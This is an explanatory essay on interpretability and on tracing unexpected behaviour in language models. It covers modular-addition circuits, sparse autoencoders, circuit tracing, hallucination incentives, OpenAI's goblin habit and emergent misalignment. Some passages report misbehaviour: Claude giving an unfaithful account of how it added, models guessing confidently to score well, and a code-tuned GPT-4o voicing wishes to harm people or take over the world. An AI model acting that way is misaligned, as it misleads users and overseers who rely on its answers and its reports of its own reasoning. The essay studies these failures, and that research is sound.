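As models grow, the first column could rise steadily while the second stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose rapidly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the improvement was much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

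This shows that a sudden jump in a score needn't mean a sudden change inside the model. But the jump still matters to someone who uses a model for accounts. They need the whole sum to be right, so for them the model does go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of model sizes.

Scoring does not account for everything. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with scores that give partial credit, models did no better than chance on some tasks until their average error fell below a certain level. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes both success and failure at prediction. The company used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict fairly accurately how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on a test of whether a model judges a decision by its outcome or by what was known at the time, larger models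 had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Smooth scoring has made the jumps much less mysterious, and people can forecast some abilities if they know in advance what to measure. But nobody has a general method for listing the abilities that a larger model will have.

### From training in general to one behaviour

Even a complete theory of training would leave many questions about particular networks open. The classifier discussed earlier recognised horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph. Training selected this method because it lowered the error, and the method worked on the test pictures too because they carried the same text. It was also very simple, probably simpler than any method that depends on the shape of a horse. Every general explanation of why training succeeds therefore applies as well to this classifier as it would to one that relied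 on the horse itself.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare their theory to physics and the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and they expect a theory of training to be too low-level to deal with questions of meaning on its own. To find out how one network adds numbers, researchers had to take it apart, and nobody would have guessed the algorithm they found just from knowing that the network had been trained to add.

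## From 2020: reading the computation inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes. The field took shape around 2020. One of its most complete successes is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied small networks trained to add two numbers modulo 113. This means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so for 100 and 20 the answer is 7.

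Their networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models. A transformer has attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and layers of ordinary units, which process the information at each position. The network they studied most closely had one layer of each kind, and its input was two numbers and an equals sign.

### Adding on a clock face

Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The hour hand turns 30° each hour, so it is at 270° at 9 o'clock, and five more hours turn it another 150°. The total is 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, the position of 2. Going past 12 needs no separate step because the hand moves in a circle.

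A network has no hand to turn, but it can store an angle A as two numbers, cos A and sin A. It can then combine two angles with the standard identities:

- cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. Finally, the network scores every possible answer. An answer with angle C scores cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 when C is the correct angle.

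On one clock, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The answer 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. With 113 positions, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On a second clock, where each hour turns the hand by 150°, the right answer still scores 1, but 1 and 3 are now far from it.

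| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the first clock | Score on the second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that added numbers modulo 113 used five clocks. Adding 1 turned their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively, where a step is 1/113 of a circle. If all five clocks had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

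### How the researchers checked

People had already found heat maps convincing even when the maps had little to do with the network, so Nanda and colleagues tested their own explanation by changing the network. Of the 512 units in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single clock. When they replaced those units' values with the formula's, the network's accuracy didn't change and its error rose by only 3%.

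They also removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five clocks greatly increased the error. Keeping the five and removing everything else cut the error by 70%, so the rest had only been adding error. This is about as strong as evidence for a mechanistic explanation gets, because it shows both that the network needs these steps and that they are nearly enough on their own.

The explanation also cleared up a puzzle about training. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Machine-learning researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Since Nanda and colleagues knew which clocks the finished network used, they could measure how much of the clock method was present at each stage of training.

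The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400, the clock method grew steadily alongside the memorised answers, although the error on new pairs barely changed. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the clock method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Over the next few thousand passes, the penalty removed the memorised answers, and the network finally succeeded on new pairs. Networks trained without this penalty or some other form of regularisation never did, unlike the image networks in the random-label experiment, which generalised fairly well without any regularisation.

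So a sudden jump in performance came from a gradual change inside the network. But the measurements don't predict when a jump will come, and researchers could make them only after they knew the method the network ended up using.

### Other sums, other methods

The clock isn't the only way for a network to add. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned quite different mechanisms for the same task. The counting network and the comparing network raised the same problem, but a textbook author chose their methods, while these networks learned theirs in training.

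Multiplication looked less readable for some time. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every possible clock speed instead of a handful. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the analysis. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
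| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write them as powers of 3, add the exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵. The result is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying is therefore the same as adding exponents on a clock with six positions. When the numbers were labelled by their exponents, a few clear speeds appeared, and the method turned out to be the familiar one. This pattern did not show in the earlier analysis of the same weights because the numbers were in the wrong order.

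### Units with several jobs

Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand, on a network that performed a single task, which they could describe exactly. Large networks perform an unknown number of tasks, and many of their units don't seem to have a single function.

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay on an image network called InceptionV1. Some of the network's units were easy to interpret, such as those that respond to curves and one that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. But another unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

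The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of values across several units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two units that represent five concepts. If we plot the values of the two units as a point on a graph, the five concepts can be directions from the centre, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. For example, "dog" could be at 0°, "apple" at 72° and "heart" at 144°.

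Later layers can detect a concept by measuring how far the point lies in its direction. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours, and negative for the others. A threshold slightly above 0.31 leaves only "dog". But if "dog" and "heart" are both present, their patterns add up to a point in the direction of "apple". The reading is 0.62 for "apple", which is absent, and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart".

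Packing features together therefore helps only if they rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained tiny networks and found that they packed features this way, sometimes in a pentagon, when the features were rare. A network trained on a large part of the internet has many rare features, since few sentences are about both a particular bridge and a particular tax form. If it uses superposition, a person who looks at one unit at a time will see fragments of many unrelated things.

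### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the list of unit values, h, computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and tries to rebuild h from them:

- f = max(0, W × h + b)
- rebuilt h = f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …
- error = squared difference between h and the rebuilt h + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here W and b are weights and offsets, and each d is the pattern of unit values for one feature. λ sets the penalty for using features, so training favors patterns that can describe each h with only a few of them. In the pentagon, a point at distance 1 in the direction of "apple" could be "apple" with strength 1 or a mixture of "dog" and "heart" with strength 1.62 each. The penalty for the mixture is more than three times as large, so the autoencoder describes the point as "apple". It would do the same when "dog" and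 "heart" really were both present, so it can repeat the network's mistake.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a language model with a single transformer layer and extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 units. Many were easy to recognise, such as those for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers set this feature to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't just active when the topic comes up.

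Anthropic developed circuit tracing to explain how a network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The researchers train features that can replace the network's ordinary units. For a particular prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. They can then diagram which features influenced which. They remove the weak links, group similar features, and test the resulting explanation on the original model by suppressing some features and adding others.

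Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For example, they gave it a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model produced "Sacramento". It had evidently computed the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

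### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. Children learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The diagram showed something else, with two lines of work going on at once:

- One handled rough sizes. Something near 36 plus something near 60 makes something near 92.
- The other handled only the last digits. A number that ends in 6 plus a number that ends in 9 makes a number that ends in 5.

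The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The features that found the last digit behaved more like an entry in a memorised table than like a clock, although a clock could also have found it, because finding the last digit is addition modulo 10.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method gives the right sum, but the diagram showed a different one. In the terms used for MYCIN, Claude's explanation is plausible but not faithful.

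Training helps explain the mismatch. The model's training text contains many explanations of addition, nearly all written by people for people, and the model learned to produce similar ones. But nothing in that text describes how a transformer might add inside its own layers, so the model had to develop a method separately during training, and there was no reason for that method to match the explanations. People also give confident but wrong accounts of their own thinking, though someone who says they added by carrying the 1 usually did.

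Some of what a model writes about its reasoning may still be true. If a model writes out a long calculation before it answers, later steps can use the earlier ones, and the answer may depend on them. The sum of 36 and 59 was short enough for the model to do without writing anything.

### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are mostly from that quarter. Even in these cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, because the features reproduce the layers imperfectly and the method doesn't explain why the attention layers draw information from some words rather than others. If that selection is the crucial step, the diagram can't explain it.

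Features may also be the wrong pieces to break a computation into, because a list of separate features can hide a fairly simple geometric structure. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found a set of features that each responded to a certain range of line lengths. But the patterns of unit values for all the lengths lay along one smooth curve, and attention layers rotated this curve to compare the current length with the maximum.

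In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the values inside a language model. They compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the unit values with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the new kinds, and the team moved most of its effort to other work.

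This test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had the labelled examples that a probe needs. Sparse autoencoders are appealing because they might find something nobody thought to label. But they have also done poorly elsewhere. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford University, cites a benchmark called AxBench on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods. Another finding recalls the sanity checks for heat maps. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, several of the usual measures of quality didn't reliably distinguish the results from those for trained networks. Some features of trained networks clearly do come from what the networks learned, but a good average score is not enough to show it.

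### Cammarata's claim that the units were readable all along

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had been solving a problem that mostly doesn't exist. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He thinks he and his colleagues misread their own evidence, and that people can study most units directly, without an autoencoder.

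His best-known example is the cat-and-car unit. When he looked at its pictures again, he saw that they shared a V shape, as in the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car at an angle. This new description can be checked, which matters because people are good at finding something in common between any two things, and the similarity could easily have been wishful. The unit also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature.

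Cammarata gives a similar account of language models, in which a unit takes on new jobs during training that develop from its original one. One unit detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the combination arbitrary, and under superposition it would be, because a network packs features together only because they seldom occur at the same time. Cammarata says a shared history always connects them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes another of Cammarata's cases, a unit that fired on "pr", on apparently random strings in web addresses, and on some Bengali. The strings decoded to words containing "pr".

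Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with layout changes that later designers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret. In the new version, which has the same size and training data, he says 99–100% of them are. If he is right, the original layer was hard to interpret because it had learned poorly, not because it had too few units.

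The most quoted number comes from Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Units in such models can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each direction, which he calls a pole, separately. In a preliminary audit, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns against taking these figures too precisely, because they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included. For example, a unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

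The 90% can't be compared directly with the result of Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of units interpretable in GPT-2 XL. As Mowshowitz points out, the models and the methods both differ. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. That model's weights haven't changed since 2019, so better tools must account for some of the rise from 1.7%, and an easier standard for some of it, but nobody has separated the two. The 2023 project scored written descriptions by how well they predicted a unit's values, which is a harder test than deciding that a unit has one main meaning.

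### Putting the claim to the test

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more careful companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper first showed that most units do little at any given moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of unit values to zero on each pass raised the model's error by only 2.9%.

Then they had AI agents write a short description of what each unit responds to. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages where the unit fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Even a vague description would often pass this test, because random text seldom has anything to do with the unit's subject. In a harder test, they switched off a unit and put in values that a model had guessed from the description. For strong responses, this repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers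 thought could be repaired. They accept that some units have unrelated jobs, and they found that their descriptions get less precise as a unit's response gets weaker.

Other researchers have reached compatible results. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary units did as well as sparse autoencoder features at describing a computation with few parts, and had traced circuits directly through the units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit contributes to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One unit in a Llama model fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times, the unit makes the word "John" more likely, which an automatic description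 of its triggers hadn't mentioned. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, units contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

All this makes it fairly likely that units are more readable than most of the field believed in 2023, but researchers disagree about how much follows from that. Some OpenAI employees called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks it offers little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). The same article quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda told readers that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture" and that its definition of a single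 meaning was too loose.

Nanda's other objection seems more important to me. He worries that even if people can understand some of what each unit does, combinations of units may matter more. A unit for pointed objects could be part of something quite different when it fires together with a unit for socks.

The two-unit network from the beginning supports his point. Its units, the count h1 and the correction h2, have clear jobs. If the output were h1 − h2 instead of h1 − 2 × h2, the units would do the same jobs, but the network would detect that at least one input is 1 rather than exactly one. To know what the network detects, one has to know how its units combine, and a large model has far more possible combinations than units.

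Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could therefore both be about right, since Cammarata counts units that have a short description and Hilton means the computation as a whole. Cammarata expects the rest to get easier as people understand more units, because each one limits what its neighbours could be doing. This has happened in other sciences. He calls the strongest version of the idea highly speculative, and nobody has yet used readable units to fully explain anything as complicated as a paragraph of ordinary prose.

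The first practical results are modest but useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used units chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search to detect harmful text. The units did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found for sparse autoencoders. The units also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

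### Whether we already know how networks work

Some researchers think this search starts from a confusion. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that we know the mechanism "because we designed and built them", and that we also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function we want them to approximate. Every computational system, they say, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes behaves in ways people can't predict or control, yet nobody concludes that databases are a mystery. They also think the word "understanding" has no technical meaning in these claims, and that the mystery helps companies sell their products.

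A common reply is that people grow networks instead of building them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares networks to plants, and also to steam engines, which ran long before a science of heat could explain them. Guest and colleagues could answer that the comparison with plants is the kind of mystification they have in mind. In a plainer version of the reply, the software engineer kripken (2026) agrees with Guest and colleagues that we know a great deal about networks, but asks whether we know enough.

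For the addition network, this knowledge was not enough. Nanda and colleagues had designed the layout, and they knew every weight and what the network was for. They knew the function it computed, addition modulo 113, more precisely than anyone can know the function of a chatbot. Their knowledge was complete on the three counts that Guest and colleagues list, but they still had to discover that the network was using angles. Other networks with the same purpose and slightly different settings learned other methods, so we can't identify a network's method from facts that are also true of the others.

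Guest and colleagues are right about the training algorithm but wrong to suppose that this settles questions about the algorithm that training produces, as Creel's distinction between the two would suggest. The same goes for another remark of theirs, which kripken quotes, that networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" can provide only correlations. Correlations in the examples did shape the addition network's weights, but "correlation" is a poor description of what the trained network does, which is to apply two trigonometric identities and get thousands of sums right that it had never seen.

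Their criticism does show, though, that "black box" is a bad name for a system in which researchers can read any number, change it, and watch what happens. The name suggests that such a system can't be understood even in principle, but as far as anybody has shown, understanding it only requires a great deal more work. Guest and colleagues are also right to ask people who say "nobody understands this" to specify what they mean by "this". A company that tells a customer or a court that its model is a mystery may still know what data it used and what it rewarded in training. "Opaque" is a better word because it lets a writer specify in what respect the system is opaque, and to whom.

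### Teaching people what a network knows

So far, success has meant that researchers could describe a computation. Another sign of understanding would be people learning from a network how to do something they couldn't do before. Chess is a good test of this because programs now play much better than any human, and a player's choice of move is easy to check.

The obvious subject was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues had found in 2021 that many human chess concepts appear inside it quite early in training, which Nanda and colleagues cite as an example of abilities that emerge quickly. But AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it presumably also contains some concepts that people lack.

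In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero. They took positions where AlphaZero had evaluated two lines of play and chosen one. Then they searched for the simplest direction in its unit values along which positions in the chosen line scored higher than those in the rejected line. Each direction they found was a candidate concept.

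Many candidate concepts would be useless to a human, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this version chose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also looked for concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

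Four leading grandmasters then worked on a set of puzzles built around some of the remaining concepts. They saw the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, then got new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set, although some improved much more than others.

The experiment tested only four players and had no comparison group that practised on other material, so some of the gain may have come from warming up or getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, players at this level, with decades of study behind them, seem to have learned something from a few examples.

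Nobody had words for the concepts, so the researchers couldn't describe them to the grandmasters. For each concept, they had only a direction among the unit values and some positions that scored highly on it. The grandmasters learned from those positions much as the network had learned from its games, and may have gained a better feel for certain moves that they couldn't fully put into words. The researchers could locate the concepts inside AlphaZero without being able to play the moves themselves.

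## From 2022: tracing behaviour that developers did not foresee

The researchers who studied addition and chess could choose behaviours that suited their methods, but developers often have to start from an odd behaviour in a finished model and work back to its cause. The need to do this became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because millions of people soon found that it could give false answers as fluently as true ones.

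### Why models give false answers with confidence

Researchers call these answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, think made-up facts originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can't infer one that never came up in training. But it has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies one.

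To estimate how often this will happen, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose somebody collects 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once in the collection. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further statements would be about people who haven't appeared yet. A model trained on the collection has no information about those people's birthdays. If it produces dates as often as they appear in ordinary text, about 20% of its statements about birthdays will be false.

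The proof rests on the idea that it is harder to write a true statement than to recognise one, because whoever writes the right date has in effect rejected 364 wrong ones. Imagine a test made up of equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can take it if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

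share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − (true options ÷ false options) − calibration error

The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and training to predict text tends to make it small. For the 20% of people it has never seen, the model can only guess whether a statement is true, so it gets half of those statements wrong, which is 10% of the whole test. Each person has two true options (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. If the calibration error is zero, at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of what the model writes about birthdays must be false.

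A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text, and this stage of training rewards accurate prediction.

The argument covers only some false answers. An earlier version of it, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent things that tend to appear several times in its training text, such as the titles of books and articles. Yet invented references were among the most notorious early failures.

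Other errors have different causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got the right number, 1. Spelling words out would not help either model produce a birthday it had never been given.

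### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after this first stage, and could in principle train them to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect about three points, compared with none if it answers "I don't know" each time. Nine of the ten popular tests the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

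OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows each model's score if a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

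By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to include a confidence level t in their instructions and take off t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. If p is 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should answer "I don't know".

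This explains why a developer who wants high scores would prefer a model that guesses. It doesn't by itself show that the tests made any model guess, because a test given after training doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. Tests could still cause them indirectly, if developers use scores to choose which version to release or reward the model during training for its answers to similar questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats these two routes separately. It adds that even a blind guess on a multiple-choice test has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance, but guessing on an open question raises the expected score only if the model has some relevant knowledge.

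The evidence that rewards matter is better. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but they have to decide how many right answers they are prepared to lose.

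OpenAI also claims that hallucinations aren't inevitable, which is more contentious. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about incentives but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some false answers whatever developers reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the right answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues counter such arguments by describing a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. This program never gives a false answer, although it is nearly useless.

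The two sides may not disagree. The proof covers any mismatch with the right answer, presumably including "I don't know", whereas OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods. The practical question is how many false answers people will tolerate from a model that attempts a useful range of questions. The incentives come from people as well as tests, since the same paper on the hallucination scale mentions evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them.

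The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds also found part of the mechanism that determines whether it answers a question or declines. Features for "can't answer" were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. A name could be familiar enough to do this even when the model didn't know the fact in question, and the model then made something up. A developer might use this mechanism to catch a particular false answer. The statistical account can't do that, but it predicts which kinds of question will lead to false answers, and it applies to models that nobody has looked inside.

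### The goblins

Almost every language model gives false answers, so a general theory of training should explain why. Some other unexpected behaviours appear only in one company's models, and these must come from something specific that company did.

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in its manner. The company began looking for verbal habits that might be responsible, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. The model was using both words in metaphors. Nobody was very worried at the time, but the increase was larger still with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

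Perhaps the internet had simply become fonder of goblins. To check, the company looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives the rate relative to the average:

- with the "Nerdy" personality: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- everywhere else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

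"Nerdy" responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses (26.7 ÷ 0.342). A general fashion for goblins should have spread the mentions much more evenly across responses.

These figures didn't yet show that training was the cause. When a user chose "Nerdy", the model received hidden instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and such instructions might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

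OpenAI tested this by comparing answers that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Differences between tasks can't explain this, since the answers being compared were to the same task. The percentage doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured those words in any dataset.

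This didn't explain the goblins in ordinary answers, where the "Nerdy" reward didn't apply. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, both with and without the "Nerdy" instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started much lower.

This is less surprising given that the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Training had made goblins more likely under one set of instructions, and nothing confined the change to those instructions. OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. A playful answer with a goblin gets a high score, so the model produces more of them. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and the next model learns the habit from those. When the company searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins.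 It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The explanation was good enough for OpenAI to act on. The company withdrew the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it was never offered with the "Nerdy" personality. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI had to add an instruction to keep goblins out, which changes what users see but not the model's weights.

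This explanation, based on how the model was trained, is fairly convincing, although the only account of it comes from OpenAI itself. The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the suspect reward and count its mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. It also doesn't separate how much of the spread came from the shared weights and how much from the reused answers, or explain why a reward for a playful style should have favoured goblins over other creatures, such as dragons.

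The account doesn't describe what changed inside the model either. Nobody identified the units or features that made the model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI didn't need them for the repair, because it could count the word in the outputs, the rewards and the training examples. This kind of investigation is much harder when the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear in the training data.

### Bad code and bad characters

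Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

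The most quoted figure is that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure better reflects how the model usually behaved, and it is still alarming for a model whose training examples contained only code.

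Betley and his colleagues tested whether any further training on code damages a model, or whether flawed code does. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. So the cause seems to have been the examples' implication that whoever was answering was an assistant that gives people dangerous code without warning them.

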